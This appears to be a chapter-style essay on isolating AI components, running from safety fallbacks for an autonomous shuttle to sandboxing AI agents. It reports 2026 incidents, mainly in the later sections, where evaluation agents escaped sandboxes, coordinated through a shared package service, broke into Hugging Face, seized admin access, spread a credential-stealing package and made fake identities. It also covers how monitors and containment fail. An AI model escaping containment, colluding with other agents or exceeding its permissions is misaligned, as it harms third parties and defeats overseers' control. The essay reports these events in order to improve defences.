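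The researchers demonstrated the system but did not measure how often it would fail over many runs. In normal driving, the network's speed commands never exceeded 1 metre per second, so the two outer zones had no effect. The researchers also made the side zones smaller than they would have for safety alone, because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide. The shuttle's operator would face the same choice on a narrow path with pedestrians on both sides.

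The rover's safe partition was also less trustworthy than its name implies. It ran a reduced version of Linux and ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software that Nesti and colleagues report sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The pendulum's safe partition ran a small real-time operating system on one processor core, which is much closer to the original idea of a simple, verifiable fallback. The rover needed two cores, and the team had to divide its network and USB ports between the partitions by trial and error.

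### An AI pilot in a fighter aircraft

One example of this arrangement is the X-62A, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified for experiments. According to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, AI software flew it in 2023 in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but the agency reports that they did not need to during the dogfights.

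The flights show that an organisation with a great deal to lose will let an unverified controller fly a crewed aircraft if something independent can take over. But like the supervisor on Baidu's minibus, a safety pilot reacts only after the vehicle has started to respond. Having someone with a test pilot's training watch each shuttle in a fleet would also cost far more than most operators could afford.

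### What the fallback and the supervisor depend on

#### A safe action must exist

Simplex and Safe-visor both depend on the fallback being able to keep the system safe from its current state. If a child steps out two metres in front of a shuttle moving at 5 metres per second, no command can prevent a collision. The decision module therefore has to limit the shuttle's speed in advance wherever a child could appear that close. With a delay of a tenth of a second and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the limit is about 3.2 metres per second. The shuttle would have to drive that slowly past every parked van, even though many have nobody behind them.

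Stopping can be dangerous, for example when a lorry is following closely or the shuttle is on a railway crossing. A drone can't simply stop. In such cases, engineers need a more capable fallback, which is harder to verify and at some point becomes as complicated as the controller it is supposed to replace.

Random disturbances also limit how long any fallback's guarantee can hold. In the heating example, the advisor could guarantee a violation probability below 1% for six hours, but over a longer period the risk would keep growing even with the advisor in full control. An operator who wants a guarantee that lasts a year has to accept a higher violation probability or build a better heater.

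#### The model must match the machine

The proofs apply only to the equations, which wet leaves can make wrong. If wet leaves halve the shuttle's braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the decision module still takes over 4.8 metres from an obstacle, a distance calculated for dry ground, and the shuttle hits the obstacle at more than 3 metres per second.

The engineers could assume wet leaves all year. The fallback would then take over at 9.2 metres, which would be safe but would cause needless stops on dry days, for instance when a bend in the path makes a lamp post appear straight ahead. Measuring the road's grip and adjusting the rule to match would avoid many of these stops, but the shuttle's safety would then depend on that measurement too.

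For the drone, Zhong and colleagues estimated the size of the random disturbances from trials on the real machine. This is good practice, though trials in an indoor laboratory can't show how a machine would behave in a storm.

#### The supervisor must see what the component misses

The most serious difficulty for a perception component is that Safe-visor's supervisor needs the full state of the system. In 2021, Zhong and colleagues left to future work the systems whose state is only partly visible. The shuttle's supervisor also can't take its distances from the perception component's list, or it would miss the same cyclists the component misses.

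Nesti and colleagues avoided this by not using camera data in the decision module. They note that LiDAR measures distance directly and that its data can be processed without a neural network. The rover's camera only had to recognise a printed code at the end of the corridor, so the experiment didn't test a decision module against a camera network that misses obstacles. The rover's network and decision module also used the same LiDAR distances. The safe partition had discarded every point more than half a metre above the ground, so neither the network nor the module could have detected an overhanging shelf at head height.

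Separate sensors can fail together. Suppose the camera network and the LiDAR each miss one cyclist in 1,000. If these failures were independent, both would miss the same cyclist once in a million. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in heavy fog that also blinds the LiDAR, both miss one cyclist in 10,000. The engineers should therefore test the two sensors together in bad weather, and the shuttle should slow down or stay in the depot when both are unreliable.

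A simple distance sensor also can't replace everything the perception component does. It can keep the shuttle from hitting an object, but it can't distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. For such errors, the supervisor would need another source of information, such as a radio signal from the traffic light, or the operator would have to choose a route without traffic lights.

#### The requirement must be precise

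An automaton can check a requirement only if someone can turn each moment of driving into a symbol. "Stay within half a metre of the vehicle" is easy to translate, and so is the more complicated rule that Zhong and colleagues gave the drone. Once it came within 0.3 metres of the vehicle on the north–south axis, it had to stay within 0.4 metres at the next step and 0.45 metres at the step after that.

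"Give way to people who want to cross" is much harder. The automaton would need a symbol for "this person wants to cross", and probably only another trained model could provide it, which would put an unverified component inside the check. The engineers could instead use a cruder rule, such as slowing down for anyone within a metre of the kerb, but the shuttle would then also slow down for people waiting for a friend.

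Some ethical requirements in the Data61 catalogue have no obvious substitute of this kind. If the perception component detects people in wheelchairs less reliably than other pedestrians, the unfairness shows up only in statistics over many journeys. A supervisor that checks one command at a time can stop the shuttle before it hits a particular person, but it can't detect that pattern. The operator would have to use the recorded lists to compare how early the component reports each group.

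## When the sandboxed component is an AI agent that may seek a way out

The language-model agent that answers passengers and changes the shuttle's stops could search for a way out of its sandbox, because it can run a command, read the error message and try something else. The shuttle's camera network can't search like this, so a fault in its software would hit a gap in the boundary only by chance. Suppose a passenger asks the agent about a connecting train and the sandbox blocks the railway's website. A persistent agent may start testing other routes to the website because reaching it would complete the task, even if it has no wish to escape.

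### Accidents and searches

Suppose a sandbox is meant to block 10,000 kinds of request but mistakenly lets one out. A faulty component that sends one random request a day has less than a 4% chance of finding the gap in a year. An agent that tries a different kind every minute will find it within a week. Ten agents that divide the kinds between them will find it in less than 17 hours.

A second wall also adds less protection against an agent than against random faults. If random faults get through each of two independent walls once in 1,000 attempts, they get through both once in a million. But an agent that gets through the first wall can stay there while it works on the second, so if searching each wall for a hole takes a week, searching both takes only two weeks.

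However, searching for a way out takes many attempts, and each one could set off an alarm. If one attempt in 1,000 sets it off, an agent that needs 5,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of going unnoticed. Monitoring is therefore much more useful against a search than against a single accident, if somebody acts on the alarm and the agent can't learn to avoid it.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, recommends treating an agent as an insider threat because of what it can reach, whatever its intentions. It describes a test in which a simulated user asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to get out of its container and send a message. The researcher learned that the model had succeeded when its email arrived. The model had also posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic noted that the model had not reached its own weights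 (the parameters that make it up) or any internal system. Because the user requested the escape, the test provides little evidence of how often the model would try unprompted. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a 2026 test in which an off-the-shelf virtual machine also failed to contain a cyber-capable model.

James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy had described the problem ten years earlier. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) asks how to build a container for testing an artificial general intelligence with unknown motives and abilities. They wanted the container to make tests reliable as well as safe, since a system that tampers with its test environment spoils the result. They also worried that the system might copy itself onto the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*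 (2017) advised developers of sandbox software to guard against information leaks, manipulation of people, and cyberattacks from inside the container. Sealing the program off completely was not a solution, because researchers still had to be able to study it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In mid-2026 OpenAI used an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, and OpenAI intended each one to work alone, but they could install copies of public software from an internal package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their tasks.

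According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
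|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for each other during training, then reached the internet | An internal team noticed in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the messages meant |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | On-call staff traced the alert to the evaluation and its message board, and advised that it could continue |
| 4–5 July | Sent so much traffic that the package service crashed | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
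| 8–13 July | Rebuilt the message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation and, on 20 July, to connect it with Hugging Face |

The alarms worked better than the response to them. Almost ten weeks passed between the first note and the decision to shut the evaluation down, although staff had seen the message board twice in that time.

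Task difficulty drove much of the search. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one. Agents that reasoned for longer also took part more often. The shuttle's operator may see almost none of this behaviour if it tests the passenger agent only on questions the agent can answer.

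Training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but found a way to copy it and was rewarded. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the break-in. A gap in a training sandbox can therefore change the agent itself by teaching it to look for gaps.

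After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from the affected environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved the monitoring already knowing what had happened.

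### The incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. CoSAI reports that Anthropic found incidents that neither it nor the affected organisations had noticed. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a credential-stealing Python package to the public index that programmers install packages from. Within an hour, the package had run on 15 systems, including a security firm's malware scanner. Anthropic concluded that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. Its safety roadmap, updated on 29 July, includes goals to restrict outgoing connections to an approved list and to prevent systems from being accidentally exposed to the internet.

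The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute wanted the agents to have a real attacker's tools. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. CoSAI reports that Mythos 5 created two fake identities, submitted malicious code to an open-source project and rewrote the history of its changes when challenged. AISI later called this an "unsanctioned supply-chain attack", an attempt to reach a program's users by corrupting software the program depends on.

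The incident's reference number is dated 28 July, and AISI published its report a week later. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design. By 1 October it could resume most evaluations. The pause was sensible, but it left a government with less information about what new models could do for about two months.

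CoSAI attributes most of the cases it lists to network access that operators either gave on purpose or exposed through misconfiguration. AISI gave access on purpose, so Anthropic's case was probably a misconfiguration. The two kinds of failure call for different remedies.

| Failure | 2026 case | The same failure with the shuttle's passenger agent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boundary that the agent broke | OpenAI | The sandbox blocks the internet, but the agent finds an unknown flaw in a service it may use | Fewer reachable services, independent barriers, and alarms that stop the run |
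| A boundary that people misconfigured | Anthropic, probably | Engineers block the internet on nineteen test machines and forget the twentieth | An automatic check before every run that tries to connect and has to fail |
| Access that people left on | AISI | Engineers allow all websites because the agent needs train times | Access to the railway's website only, and live monitoring |

A stronger virtual machine would not have helped with the second or third failure, because in those cases the agent had no isolation barrier to break through.

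An agent can also have too much access inside a boundary that works perfectly. CoSAI describes an assistant that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class. The gym's booking system accepted the request because it didn't check whose reservation it was. The shuttle's passenger agent needs permission to cancel stops. If the system doesn't check who asked for each stop, the agent could strand one passenger to get another home sooner. Engineers can prevent this by giving the agent a separate permission for each passenger's request.

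### What separate sandboxes share

OpenAI's agents had separate sandboxes, but many of them could write to the same package service. The first message board required no software flaw, because the shared credentials OpenAI had given the agents for installing software also let them save files.

Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference would have exposed the problem. Suppose the shuttle's operator tests the passenger agent and a maintenance agent in separate sandboxes, under a policy that forbids either from affecting the other. Both can save files on the same package service. The passenger agent saves a file whose name is a request for help, and the maintenance agent then asks for a list of files, which includes that name. If the engineers delete the passenger agent's actions and repeat the sequence, the list no longer includes it. The passenger agent has changed what the maintenance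 agent receives, which violates the policy even though both sandboxes are intact.

The messages changed what OpenAI's agents did as well as what they knew. One agent noted that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to join in, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Testing any of these agents alone would not have revealed how it would respond to the others.

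The influence also outlasted individual runs. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the service, and used it to regain administrator access. Resetting each sandbox between runs therefore isn't enough if the service keeps its files. Engineers also can't treat the runs as independent when they calculate a failure rate, because one agent's discovery can cause a thousand other runs to fail on the same day.

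The pattern in the Data61 catalogue isolates a component from the rest of the AI system. For agents, the isolation also has to cover the test equipment. Engineers should list everything that two sandboxes can both write to, including package servers, caches, logs and databases. They could then give each sandbox its own copy of the package service, which takes storage and upkeep, or let all sandboxes read one copy that none can change. Agents could still send covert signals through a read-only service's response times, but this would be much slower than using a message board. OpenAI initially removed the service from the affected environment, which closes the channel completely. Engineers then have to install every package in advance, and an agent that turns out to need another one can't finish its task.

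### Whether better sandboxes would be enough

At the end of September, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green took up this question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), which aims mainly to assess other people's arguments and starts with the record of the incidents. Green criticises OpenAI for doing nothing when a team saw the message board in May, and for rebuilding the package service in July without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks. Green also notes that outside investigators were still finding traces of agent activity on public websites, and that an agent in OpenAI's latest training run had just reached a remote chatbot.

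This record partly supports the view that sandboxing would have been enough if OpenAI had done it properly. Staff could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and patched the known flaw before 19 July. Both are ordinary security measures that require no new understanding of AI.

But patches fix only known flaws, and the agents also found several previously unknown ones. OpenAI announced stronger isolation in August, yet in September it paused training of its latest internal model because of the chatbot incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers safeguards from training to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarizes that document, reports that the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

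Another possibility is to rely more on the model's own restraint. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. CoSAI objects that such safeguards vary between providers and versions, and that further training can remove them. A shuttle operator who downloads an agent's weights may not know what further training the agent has had.

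The tests that most need a sandbox are also those in which a model is least likely to refuse a dangerous task. Evaluators switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse so that they can measure the most it can do. Leaving the safeguards on would be safer, but evaluators would learn less about what the model could do for someone who had removed them. These tests need both the strongest isolation and close monitoring, because either may fail.

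### Limiting damage through the environment

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* is about limiting the damage an agent can do, on the assumption that it will sometimes misbehave. At first, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked the user for permission before changing files, running commands or using the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests and became less attentive as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent write only inside the user's workspace and blocks the network by default, which cut the number of requests by 84%. The isolation made the agent more useful because it could work inside the boundary without interruption.

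One exercise shows why Anthropic doesn't rely on the model for protection. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, including one to send the employee's credentials to an outside address. The model complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the authorised user, a filter had little to recognise as suspicious. Blocking the outgoing connection would have kept the credentials from being sent, whatever the model decided.

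Anthropic uses three levels of isolation, and each limits the agent in a different way:

- The code that Claude runs for users of its chat website stays in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. It can do little damage, but it can't reach the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions.
- Claude Code runs in a sandbox on the user's computer. It can do much more there, but the user has to understand the commands that it asks permission to run.
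- Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen. This suits people who can't judge commands, but starting a whole virtual machine takes longer.

The virtual machine caused two further problems. In the first version, a failure at start-up made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside. The isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Unless engineers build monitoring into the sandbox, isolation can therefore hide the repeated attempts that would reveal an agent is looking for a way out.

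Anthropic also found that files could leave through an approved destination that the product has to contact to work. It concluded that approving a destination gives the agent every function available there, and restricted what could be sent there. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's package service. If the shuttle's agent needs train times, the operator should let it request only those from the railway's website. The agent then can't buy a ticket for a stranded passenger, but few operators would want it to do that unsupervised.

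### Choosing isolation test by test

AISI chooses the level of isolation separately for each evaluation. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from AISI, describes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits which tools a model can use, host isolation protects the machine that runs the sandbox, and network isolation limits which other systems the model can reach. The evaluation program runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. Evaluators can use containers for simple tests, a cluster of containers for more complex environments, or virtual machines for high-risk tests.

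This flexibility avoids much of the loss of usefulness. AISI built the toolkit partly because existing sandboxes could run code securely but might not let an agent use files or the internet, which many realistic tasks require. But people may choose wrongly. In the July test, the network was open, so even perfect host isolation would have protected AISI's computers but not the open-source project.

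The toolkit's description lists accidental damage to infrastructure as the primary concern and defences against models that attack their sandboxes as ongoing research. Those priorities are still right for the shuttle's perception component. But the 2026 incidents suggest that evaluators should start a capable agent with no network access and require a reason for every connection they add.

### Offline training and a central halt

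On 23 October OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company tested offline environments by having its strongest models attack them. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had isolated. The tests were meant to find such gaps, and OpenAI could fix the ones it found, but the results also give a reason to doubt that the first round found them all.

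Training offline makes the environment less realistic. If the shuttle's passenger agent practises on a saved copy of the railway's website, it may never encounter a train cancelled five minutes ago or a page whose layout has changed. Engineers can reduce this fidelity problem by updating the copy often and adding simulated cancellations. They would still need to test the agent later on the live website, with tight limits on what it can send.

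Cutting off access can also encourage an agent to search for a way out. OpenAI traces the first attempt, on 8 May, to a spreadsheet task with links to documents the agent could not open. An offline environment will produce many more such tasks unless engineers supply everything the tasks need. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

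OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research workload in which a model produces output. The system halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents took 17,600 actions in four and a half days, according to CoSAI, or about 163 an hour. At that rate, they would complete fewer than two more actions before the halt took effect.

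The decision is likely to take much longer. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30. In that hour the agents could take about 160 actions. This is still much faster than in July, when eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that ended the evaluation. Automatic halts would be faster, but every false alarm would interrupt legitimate research.

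Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself goes down. One fault could therefore interrupt work across the company, which is acceptable for research that can resume later. This design would also suit the shuttle's passenger agent, since the shuttles can follow a fixed timetable without the agent. A component that a moving shuttle depends on needs a fallback controller, because cutting off the component's output could cause an accident.

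### The Guillotine proposal

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes redesigned hardware for models that might study their sandbox to escape from it. Some processor cores run only the model, and others run only the hypervisor that controls it. Each group has its own memory and caches, and the model's cores have no physical connection through which they could read the hypervisor's memory. This removes covert channels that depend on the model and the hypervisor sharing a cache.

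The model can use a device only through a monitored connection, which Mickens and colleagues call a port. To send something over the network, the model goes through these steps:

1. It writes a request in a small region of memory that it shares with the hypervisor.
2. It sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the network device itself.
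4. The hypervisor core puts the result in the shared region and sends an interrupt back.

A separate detector looks for signs of misbehaviour, and the hypervisor can then move the model between six levels of isolation. Under "probation", for example, it restricts the model's inputs or outputs or keeps more detailed logs. Under "severed", it closes all ports but leaves the cores switched on so investigators can examine the model's memory. The physical fail-safes include disconnecting the network cables and, as a last resort, flooding the data centre. Mickens and colleagues also want laws that would require potentially dangerous models to run on such machines.

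The design would give much stronger protection than a hypervisor that shares a processor with the model, but operators would have to buy new chips. The graphics processors sit behind monitored ports, so any delay there could slow down everything the model does. The hardware also stops the model from adding new program code to its own cores, so an agent that writes programs would have to run them on another computer, which it would reach through a port.

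The 2026 trouble began on that other computer. OpenAI's sandboxes were machines that carried out the agents' commands, so protecting the hardware that ran the models would not by itself have protected the package service. Guillotine could have logged and blocked the commands on their way to the sandboxes, but only if the detector had recognised them as harmful. A request to a package service looks ordinary in an environment where agents routinely install software.

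Guillotine hypervisors also refuse to connect to each other, so that models can't work together to improve themselves. This also rules out useful cooperation, such as one agent checking another's work over a direct connection. Two models could still leave notes for each other on an ordinary server that accepts connections from both. Guillotine's security certificate would identify them to the server as potentially dangerous models, but the owner would still have to stop the server from storing the notes.

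Building such a machine to answer passengers' questions would be excessive. The shuttle's operator could adopt a cheaper part of the idea, a physical switch that disconnects the passenger agent's computer from everything else. Staff could use the switch without waiting for software to respond, and the shuttles would go back to their printed timetable.
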